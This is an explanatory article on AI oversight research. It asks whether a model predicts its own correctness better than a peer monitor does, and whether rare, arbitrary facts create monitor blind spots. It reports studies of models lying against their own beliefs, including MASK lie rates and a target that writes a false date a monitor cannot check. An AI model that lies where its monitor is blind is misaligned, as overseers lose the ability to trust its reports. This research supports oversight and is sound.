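# Facts an AI model knows and its monitor does not: predicting blind spots in oversight

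## What a monitor can miss when it lacks a fact

Language models now produce far more text than people can read, so the companies that run them often have a second model check the first. The first model is called the target, and the second, which judges the target's answers or predicts whether they will be right, is called the monitor. Much of the research uses a peer monitor, which is about the same size as the target but was trained separately. Without a search tool or documents, a monitor has only what it learned in training, and the target may know facts that it does not. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can predict which facts these are from how often they appear in training text and from the size of the models.

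In an invented example, the Tarnholt Button Museum opened in a small town in 1931. Someone asks the target for the year, and it answers "1931". The monitor sees the question and the answer and must judge whether the answer is right. How well it can judge this depends on which of the two models has learned the date.

| Who knows the year | What the monitor can do | Blind spot? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Confirm 1931, and catch any other year | No |
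| Only the target | Guess whether the stated year is right | Yes |
| Only the monitor | Catch the target's wrong guess | No |
| Neither model | Reject the answer without checking it, and nearly always be right | No |

A blind spot is a set of questions on which the monitor's verdicts are little better than chance although the target knows the answers. When neither model knows the answer, the monitor can simply reject every date it does not recognise. It will almost always be right, because the target is guessing among several hundred plausible years and will almost always miss. When only the target knows the answer, the same policy fails badly because it keeps rejecting true answers. The monitor cannot easily tell the two situations apart, because in both it has a question, a plausible year and no remembered fact to check the year against.

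### Whether the answer is true, and whether the target knows it

A monitor may be unable to tell whether "1931" is true or whether the target knows the year, and these two failures are easy to confuse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a separate measure for each question. For P(True), a model sees a question with a proposed answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. They call this a question about the world, even when the model is judging its own answer. P(IK), short for "I know", concerns the model itself. The model sees only the question, and an extra output trained for the purpose gives the probability that the model will answer correctly.

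A monitor can have either the fact or good evidence about the target without having the other. If it has learned the date, it can mark 1931 as true without being able to tell whether the target knew the date or guessed it. A monitor that knows nothing about the museum, buttons or Tarnholt may still have a record of 200 answers the target gave about small museums, 180 of them right. It can then reasonably assign a 90% probability to "1931" being correct.

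That shortcut works only if the target says what it knows. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate a model's statement from its belief, and its belief from the truth. They first give the model a reason to say something false about a fact, then find its belief by asking about the fact several times in neutral terms. They count a wrong answer that matches the belief as an honest mistake, and a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, since it would mislead somebody in the scenarios they use. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 lied on between 27% and 63% of the examples. Suppose the target knows the museum opened in 1931 but writes 1913 in a grant application. A monitor that knows the date catches the error, though it can't tell from the date alone whether the target lied or slipped. A monitor that doesn't know the date and relies on the target's good record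 accepts the error. A blind spot mostly causes false alarms when the target is honest, but it also lets falsehoods through when the target sometimes contradicts what it knows.

Kadavath and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard a question is in general. For a question about an obscure museum, one can reasonably predict that hardly any model would know the answer, without access to the target model. Only what the target's own signals add beyond this general difficulty counts as self-knowledge, so the experiments need a second model for comparison.

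### What counts as knowing

The table's reliability depends on the test for whether a model knows a fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) asks a model each question eight times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. It labels a fact known if at least 75% of the usable answers are right, weak if at least 25% but fewer than 75% are, and unknown below that. With eight usable answers, a known fact has at least six right, a weak fact has two to five, and an unknown fact has one or none. Running this test on both models would place most facts in one of the table's four rows, but weak facts would not fit neatly into any of them.

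This tests recall, which means producing a fact learned in training without looking it up. A monitor has an easier job because the answer is already in front of it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model has encoded a fact if it can supply the missing detail when given the passage that leads up to it. It knows the fact if it can answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions (when did this museum open, and which museum opened then). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Most models found reversed questions harder to answer from memory, but these questions were no harder in multiple choice, which tested recognition.

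A monitor that could never produce "1931" unprompted might therefore still recognise it, so a four-way table built from recall tests alone will probably count too many blind spots. The size of the overcount is unclear, because multiple choice puts the right year next to three wrong ones, while a monitor sees one year by itself. It also depends on which facts are tested. Calderon and colleagues used facts they describe as relatively prominent, from an encyclopedia that training sets favour. Aijaz and colleagues used obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, and for 91–98% of those labelled unknown, their models never produced the right answer in eight tries. They interpret this as missing knowledge. It could also be a very deep failure of recall, since they did not try the leading passage as a prompt, but a monitor that had to produce such a fact itself would fail in either case.

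### Hidden states, probes and AUC

Researchers can try to predict whether the target will be right by asking a monitor for its verdict or by looking inside a model. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, here to predict whether the target will answer correctly.

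Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, build theirs as follows. They feed a question to a model and save the hidden state at the question's last token, before any answer exists. They let the target answer, and label the question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over thousands of questions they then fit a logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and p is the predicted chance that the target is right. Training adjusts only w and b. The language model stays as it was.

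The probe is a self-probe if h comes from the target, and a peer probe if h comes from another model that reads the same question. A peer probe still has to predict the *target's* success, so it gives some idea of what an outside model can work out from its own processing of the question. Ashuach and colleagues think of a hidden state as having a public and a private part. The public part carries features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its subject and the kinds of names in it. The private part carries information peculiar to one model, such as whether its memory search succeeded. A peer probe can read the public part but has no direct access to the target's private part.

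To compare probes, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a predictor scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Six invented questions are enough to compute one by hand:

| Question | Target's answer | Self-probe score | Peer-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | Right | 0.7 | 0.5 |
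| C | Right | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| F | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. The self-probe scores the right answer higher in all of them except C and D, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The peer probe orders six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67. The self-knowledge advantage is the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best peer probe. Here it is 0.22, though measured gaps are far smaller.

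Plain accuracy would mislead on rare facts. If the target knows one fact in ten, a monitor that predicts every answer will be wrong scores 90% without distinguishing the facts the target knows from those it doesn't. Its AUC is 0.5, because all its scores tie and a tie counts as half. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every question half the probability it should have would get the same AUC as one that gave the right probabilities.

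### Why there are so many rare facts, and why a model has to store them

Most facts appear rarely in training text. Zipf's law, originally about words, holds that an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. If the most common of a million facts appears a million times, the fact at rank 1,000 appears 1,000 times, the one at rank 100,000 appears 10 times, and the last appears once. The 900,000 facts ranked below 100,000 each appear fewer than ten times. These rare facts form the long tail, which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, describe as information that appears rarely or only once. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) pictures each model as having a cutoff along this curve. The model memorises the facts above the cutoff and misses those below, and a larger model's cutoff lies further down.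 Even the strongest models answered only about 22–28% of questions correctly on the most obscure of Li's seven tiers, and Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky guesses.

Rarity matters less when a monitor can work out the answer. It can multiply two six-digit numbers even if it has never seen that pair multiplied. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts, such as arithmetic, from arbitrary ones, whose truth nobody could determine from the rest of the training data. The founding years Li asks about, including those of museums, are arbitrary. General knowledge might narrow a founding year to an era of about 500 years, but the model must still store log₂ 500, or about 9, bits to identify the year. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that a model with B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K possible values,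 must get some of them wrong when B/M is below log₂ K, even though it saw them in training. Related facts can take less memory. If one law had founded ten museums in the same year, a model could store the law once and infer each museum's founding year from it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect this to judging answers. They use a language model's own probabilities to answer the yes-or-no question "Is it valid?" for a set of statements, half true and half random false ones. For arbitrary facts absent from training, the error rate can approach one half, which is close to the monitor's position with the button museum. They also derive a minimum error rate for a newly trained model with well-calibrated probabilities. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions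 wrong.

A fact can create this kind of blind spot only if it is both arbitrary and rare in training data. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but it appears so often that nearly every model has learned it. The multiplication is rare, but a monitor can redo it.

### The hypothesis

Together, these points suggest that the target's advantage in judging itself comes mostly from rare facts. A peer has usually learned the common facts too, and the public part of the hidden state is enough to predict whether the target will get them right. But whether the target has stored a rare fact is private. If so, someone could list a monitor's likely blind spots before deployment by looking for rare facts. This argument depends on four claims.

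- The advantage exists at all. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, argue that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.
- Peers know different rare facts. If every model of a given size stored the same ones, a peer's hidden state would reveal the target's success almost as well as the target's own, and rare facts would produce no blind spots between peers.
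- The advantage grows as facts get rarer. It need not grow without end, since far enough down the tail the target knows almost nothing either, and questions pass from "only the target" to "neither model".
- Somebody can measure how rare a fact is. Kandpal and colleagues count the training documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as Dante and Florence for the poet's birthplace, but this needs access to the training text, which many developers do not publish.

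## Testing whether a model predicts its own correctness better than a peer does

The simplest way to test for a self-knowledge advantage is to have the target model and a peer both predict when the target will be right. This takes four steps.

1. Put several thousand questions to the target and save its answers.
2. Grade the answers, so that every question has a label of right or wrong.
3. Train one predictor from the target and one from a peer, on the same questions and labels.
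4. Score both predictors on questions they did not see in training, and compare the results.

If the target has useful information about its own success that another model can't get from the question, its own predictor should be more accurate than the peer's. The two models should then swap roles, because the first result might only mean that the target is better at predicting any model's success, including its own.

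A researcher can build the predictor as a probe or by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further to predict correctness. A probe picks up only what a simple formula can extract from the model's hidden states. Fine-tuning can use more complicated signals, but it changes the model, so the one making the predictions differs slightly from the one that gave the answers.

The predictor may see the target's answer or only the question, which changes what the test measures. If a peer has learned when the button museum opened, it can check the target's answer of "1931" when that answer is shown. A stronger peer could therefore predict the target's correctness better than the target does, without any information about the target. If the researcher hides the answer, the peer has to estimate whether the target will get the date right. The peer's own knowledge still helps a little, because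 a question that is hard for the peer is probably hard for the target too.

### Llama and Qwen judging each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* has the fullest version of this test. Xiao and colleagues let the models answer MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, in paragraph-length responses, which a judge model graded using the answer key. They then fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as predictors on about 10,000 graded questions for each target model and tested them on about 3,500 more. Each predictor had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the named target would be right, and the probability it gave to "yes" was used as its prediction.

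| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUC, answer hidden | AUC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

With the answer hidden, Llama was right 77.6% of the time when predicting its own correctness, and Qwen was right 78.2% of the time when predicting Llama's. A predictor that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right. But the AUCs show that both predictors learned something, and that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

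Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 0.031, but Qwen was the better predictor of both targets. Averaging over the two targets cancels out this difference in general skill. Self-prediction then averages 0.755 and peer prediction 0.743, a difference of about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. All three differences favor self-prediction, but none is convincing by itself, because an AUC from 3,500 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.009. The results are consistent with the view of Xiao and colleagues that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, but also with a very small advantage.

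Showing the judge the answer changed the results a great deal. Qwen judged Llama's answers with an AUC of 0.875, against 0.788 for Llama judging its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU. Qwen was also better at judging Llama's answers than its own, probably because a model has trouble catching errors that come from gaps in its own knowledge. They found a similar pattern when they compared five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUCs between 0.819 and 0.844 on the other four models' answers and 0.794 on its own.

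If self-knowledge adds little, training a predictor on many models might work better. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with copies of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on one target model. The predictors were given the answers to judge. The eight-model predictor reached an AUC of 0.890 against 0.857 for Llama3.1-8B, and 0.865 against 0.811 for Gemma3-27B. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers (0.867 against 0.835). It outperformed a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers at predicting that model's correctness, although Phi-3-mini was not among the eight.

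The eight-model predictor trained on eight times as many graded answers as any single-target one, so part of its lead may come from being better trained to check answers. The target's identity mattered little. In a version that saw only the letter the target chose, removing the target's name from the training data lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. So on MMLU, most of what predicts a model's success is the same for every model. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar result with probes on full test sets, where their models agreed on about 80% of factual questions.

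### Behaviour that models do predict better in themselves

Some experiments have found that a model predicts itself clearly better than a peer does, mostly on things other than correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict details of the answers they would give, such as the second character of their continuation of a sentence. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new sets of prompts. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

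Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o so that its answers changed, without telling it how its self-predictions should change. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

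They suggest that the model works through the answer it would give and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the advantage disappeared when the property depended on a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write. The advantage also disappeared when the question was whether Llama would give way to hints or pushback, which Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

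A model might predict that it would answer "1931" and still be unable to predict whether the museum opened that year. To predict its own correctness, it needs a further signal, such as how strongly it favours that year over others, and that signal has to track whether the answer is true.

Researchers also dispute the source of the advantage in *Looking Inward*. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between two differently trained models may make each better at predicting itself, without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related objection from another group, which found that models predict similar models better, and that they predict themselves no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. For oversight, the distinction matters mainly in choosing a monitor.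 If the advantage comes from similarity, a close relative of the target could have some of the advantage that an unrelated peer lacks.

Two further papers found that models without special training have an advantage in predicting or explaining their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models on average predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped an outside predictor more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce written reasoning.

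### Tests from 2026 that found no advantage

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran Binder's comparison on a wider range of behaviour. They collected odd things that models did in response to realistic prompts, then measured whether a particular edit to the prompt would stop the behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict how such edits would affect itself and the other model, using 23,944 examples for each model being predicted. On well over a thousand new cases for each, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

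Another group had found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, where the only edit was to remove a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile. Or both models may still have been learning how the target generally behaves, and private information would help only after that. If so, a null result from a varied dataset is weaker evidence than one from a narrow dataset of the same size.

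Larger models have not done noticeably better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. Each model saw the exact test questions and forecast how often it would behave in a certain way. These forecasts correlated with the model's real behaviour at 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when the model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.35. A model's forecasts fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

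One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model answers correctly in each MMLU subject. The other models' scores predicted where a model would fail far better than its own forecast did. Their average correlated with the model's actual scores at 0.83, while its forecast correlated at 0.43.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. Each model answered yes or no to whether it could answer a given question correctly. On the factual benchmarks, a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models accounted for most of their answers, with some models more inclined to answer yes than others. When two models disagreed, the one that answered yes was hardly more likely to be right, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. But a yes or no leaves out a lot of information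 about the model's confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used the model's written reasoning about its confidence predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own yes or no. The model's hidden states could contain further information that doesn't appear in its reply.

Positive results need a control for cues in the question as well as a comparison with a peer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which a model reads a claim that contradicts something it knows, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Earlier researchers had measured from the hidden states how strongly the model still held the true belief, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A simple classifier trained only on the two names, such as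 "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them, did better, with 50% and 57%.

The comparison wasn't equal, because the classifier had up to 450 training examples and the models had only 30 in their prompts. But it does show that the names alone contain enough information to produce the earlier result. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues asked models to predict labels based on their hidden states, but chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

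The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Models show the clearest advantage when predicting small features of their answers that they can compute in one pass. So far, they have shown at most a very small advantage in predicting their own correctness on ordinary benchmarks.

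### What a correctness probe may be reading

Even a probe that predicts correctness well may have learned something other than whether the target knows the answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests a particularly simple probe on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe takes a model's average hidden state on questions it got right and its average on questions it got wrong, then scores each new question by its position along the line between them. On trivia questions, the probe achieved AUCs of 0.734 to 0.826.

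Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor on an unrelated model's numerical summaries of the question text. This outside predictor beat the probe on trivia for five of the six targets, but the probe did better on other kinds of fact. In predicting whether a target would correctly name the country a city is in, the trivia-trained probe scored 0.732 to 0.880 and the text predictor 0.663 to 0.710. The text predictor had apparently learned which trivia topics the target was bad at, which was of limited use elsewhere. They take the probe's better transfer as a sign of a real internal signal. However, they didn't test a peer's hidden states, so the signal could be one that any capable language model has.

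The probe did not transfer to mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its AUCs were between 0.499 and 0.601, close to guessing. It scored 0.782 to 0.858 on bare sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the presence of numbers doesn't explain the failure. One plausible reason is that success on a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet, while a fact is either available or not when the question ends. A developer can't assume that a monitor's probe trained on factual questions will also work on reasoning.

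A probe can detect how difficult a question is in general. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes on four reasoning models ranked problems by difficulty in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.926, and surface features of the text explained about half the variation in probe readings. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to predictions across questions once a baseline includes question difficulty. Those hidden states could still be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

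A benchmark can make the problem worse if it mixes the wrong questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes test sets that combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on these by detecting a recent year in the question. To address this, the paper adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model often gets wrong although the facts were probably in its training data. It then counts only the probe's improvement over a classifier given the year, length, subject and keywords. If the predictor can also read the answer, there are more cues to rule out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where the model writes its own answer.

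A probe may also pick up familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined, the highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Recognising a name differs from knowing a date, but the two usually go together because both are more likely when a person is mentioned often. For people this famous, a peer's hidden states would carry much the same signal.

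The target's opinion of its own answer is harder to separate from whether the answer is correct, because the two usually agree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each mathematics or film question, kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and asked the model whether each answer was correct. The models confidently rejected some right answers and confidently endorsed some wrong ones.

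A probe that tracks the truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones. Lu trained probes on correctness labels alone in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. Because Lu selected cases where truth and opinion conflict, the result doesn't show how often such probes fail in ordinary use. The probes also read the hidden state after the answer, whereas those in the button-museum tests read it before.

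A monitor can still benefit from the target's estimate of its own correctness, since a peer may not be able to infer it. But a probe that reads this estimate will repeat its errors, and will be least useful when the target is confidently wrong.

### How a benchmark average can hide rare facts

Most of these tests report one number for a whole benchmark, which could hide a large advantage on rare facts. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, 900 concern common facts and 100 concern rare ones. The target gets 810 of the common questions right and 20 of the rare ones. Its AUC compares each of the 830 right answers with each of the 170 wrong ones, which makes 141,100 pairs.

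Only 20 × 80 = 1,600 of those pairs, or 1.1%, pair a rare fact the target gets right with a rare fact it gets wrong. Suppose the self-probe orders 80% of these pairs correctly and the peer probe only 60%, while they do equally well on all the others. The self-knowledge advantage is then 0.20 on rare facts but about 0.002 on the whole benchmark. Another 46% of the pairs match a common fact the target gets right with a rare one it gets wrong, and a peer probe can order most of those correctly just by detecting which question is obscure.

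MMLU has the same problem to an unknown degree, since nobody in these studies sorted its questions by how often the facts appear in training data. Its format also adds some noise, because a model guessing among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores across MMLU subjects is specific to one model, which leaves a model little room to predict its own scores better than a peer does. But their estimate is for whole subjects, and two models with the same history score may know different historical facts.

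## Repeating the test on questions where the models disagree

Two models of similar size usually succeed and fail on the same questions, so a peer's hidden states can predict the target's success well without any information about the target. If they indicate that the peer will answer correctly, the target probably will too. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap had hidden a self-knowledge advantage in earlier tests. To remove the overlap, they scored their probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly.

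This subset corresponds roughly to the two middle rows of the button-museum table, where only the target or only the monitor knows the year. A probe that scores well on it can distinguish the monitor's blind spots from questions where the monitor knows more than the target.

### Three models and five sets of questions

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each served in turn as the target, with the other two as peers. They answered questions from three factual datasets (10,000 each from TriviaQA and HotPotQA, and 4,000 from Mintaka) and two mathematics datasets (10,000 problems from MATH and about 1,000 from GSM1K). HotPotQA questions normally come with documents that contain the answer, but here the models had to answer from memory. They could give only short answers to factual questions, but wrote out their working for mathematics problems.

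Ashuach and colleagues read the hidden states at every fifth layer, trained a separate probe on each, and averaged the AUCs. They split the questions into ten parts and scored each part with probes trained on the other nine. They also used an embedding model as another outside predictor. It converts text into numbers for purposes such as search and doesn't answer questions.

On the full test sets, the best peer probe did about as well as the self-probe for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on facts. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models, so its lead may only mean that Gemma represents questions better. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

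Because the models agree so often, Ashuach and colleagues see two possible explanations for the full-set results. The models may have no private signal of correctness. Or each may have one, but Gemma's signal about its own success substitutes so well for the target's signal that it hides the target's advantage.

To decide between these, they trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on the disagreements. They didn't train on the disagreements alone because the target always fails there when the peer succeeds, so a peer probe could detect the peer's success and predict the opposite for the target.

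### An advantage on facts but not in mathematics

On the questions where the models disagreed, the self-probe beat the best peer probe in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network. In mathematics, the peer probes matched or beat the self-probes for every target.

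On factual questions, the advantage was near zero or slightly negative in the first layers, became reliably positive about 25–40% of the way through the network, and kept growing in later layers. On MATH it stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative. Ashuach and colleagues connect the growth on factual questions to earlier research that found models retrieving facts about a subject in their middle layers. A signal about whether the retrieval worked could hardly appear before that. They think success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect.

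They also tested how much of the signal comes from the names in a question. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, so the museum question would become something like "This text discusses Tarnholt and the button museum". They gave this sentence to the target and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the target would answer the *original* question correctly. These probes kept 53.7% of the original performance on Mintaka, 73.5% on HotPotQA and 75.0% on TriviaQA, where performance is the AUC minus 0.5. For example, if a probe had an AUC of 0.74 on full questions, keeping 75% would mean an AUC of 0.68 on the reduced ones.

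The figure for MATH was 75.6%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On GSM1K, the probe's score fell to about 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Savings accounts and dollar amounts appear in both easy and hard word problems.

Much of what a correctness probe learns about facts is therefore how the target reacts to the names in the question. The test separates names from the rest of the question, but it doesn't separate public signals from private ones, because the shortened sentence still went through the target, which may recognise an obscure name that a peer doesn't. Ashuach and colleagues also scored these probes on all the questions, not only the disagreements, so nobody knows how much of the self-knowledge advantage comes from names.

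### How small the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage on facts as about 5%. This doesn't mean 0.05 of AUC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

share closed = (self-probe AUC − best peer AUC) / (1 − best peer AUC)

Dividing the difference in AUC by this share gives 1 minus the best peer's AUC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so the best peer's AUC was 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50 and the self-probe's was 0.53. The table repeats this calculation for other results from the paper's appendix, which adds the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and a peer.

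| Target | Dataset | Difference in AUC | Share closed | Best peer AUC (calculated) | Self-probe AUC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | +0.034 | 6.8% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | +0.018 | 3.5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | +0.015 | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3-32B | TriviaQA | +0.022 | 4.1% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mintaka | +0.032 | 6.4% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
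| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | −0.010 | −3.0% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | −0.011 | −1.8% | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The last two columns come from rounded figures, so they could be off by about 0.02, or by 0.05 for Llama on MATH.

Given two questions on which the models disagree, one that Gemma got right and one that it got wrong, Gemma's own probe picks out the one it got right about 53% of the time, and the best peer probe does so about half the time. On the whole TriviaQA test set, the figures are 75% and 73%, so both probes lose nearly all their predictive power on the disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues expected lower scores on these questions, because models tend to disagree where they are uncertain.

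The advantage was no bigger for the larger model, Qwen-3-32B. It was significant on TriviaQA and HotPotQA but absent on Mintaka. Adding Qwen-3-32B as a peer also weakened the original result a little. All nine factual differences for the smaller models stayed positive, but those for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B on Mintaka were no longer significant. The significance tests treat the results from the ten parts of the data as independent, but the probes for any two parts share most of their training questions, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

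On MATH, both probes did much worse than guessing when Llama was the target. This can happen when a score measures only how hard a question looks. On a disagreement subset, one model's success is the other's failure, so such a score must get AUCs that add up to 1 when the two models swap roles. If it gets 0.6 with one model as the target, it gets 0.4 with the other. The results for Gemma and Llama roughly fit this pattern, although each target's best peer may have been a third model. This suggests that in mathematics the self-probes and peer probes were both mostly detecting shared difficulty.

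### How choosing the disagreements penalises the peer

The disagreement subset removes the peer's shortcut, but it also turns the shortcut into a handicap. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each gets half of them right, and they agree on 80%:

| | Peer right | Peer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 400 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 400 |

Suppose also that the peer's hidden states reveal perfectly whether the peer will be right, but nothing else, and that the target's hidden states reveal nothing. The peer probe learns to give a high score whenever the peer will be right. Take one question that the target gets right and one that it gets wrong. The peer probe orders them correctly if the peer is right on the first and wrong on the second, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two scores tie with a probability of 0.32, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.64 +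 0.16 = 0.80.

On the 200 disagreement questions, the peer is right exactly when the target is wrong. The peer probe scores all of the target's failures above all of its successes, so its AUC is 0. The self-probe has no information, and its AUC is 0.5 on both the full set and the disagreements. That is 0.30 below the peer probe on the full set and 0.50 above it on the disagreements, even though the target has no self-knowledge.

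A peer probe trained on the disagreements instead would learn to reverse the signal and get an AUC of 1, which is the outcome Ashuach and colleagues wanted to avoid. But the peer's hidden states contain the same information in both cases. Only the choice of training questions changes the score from 0 to 1, so neither score measures how useful the peer is for predicting the target.

Real hidden states reveal much less than this, but the differences to explain are also much smaller. Suppose both probes perform at chance on the disagreement subset, except that the peer's hidden states reveal the peer's own result on 3% of the questions. The peer probe then ranks those questions the wrong way round, and its AUC falls from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.97² = 0.47. That gap of 0.03 is about as large as the largest gaps in the table.

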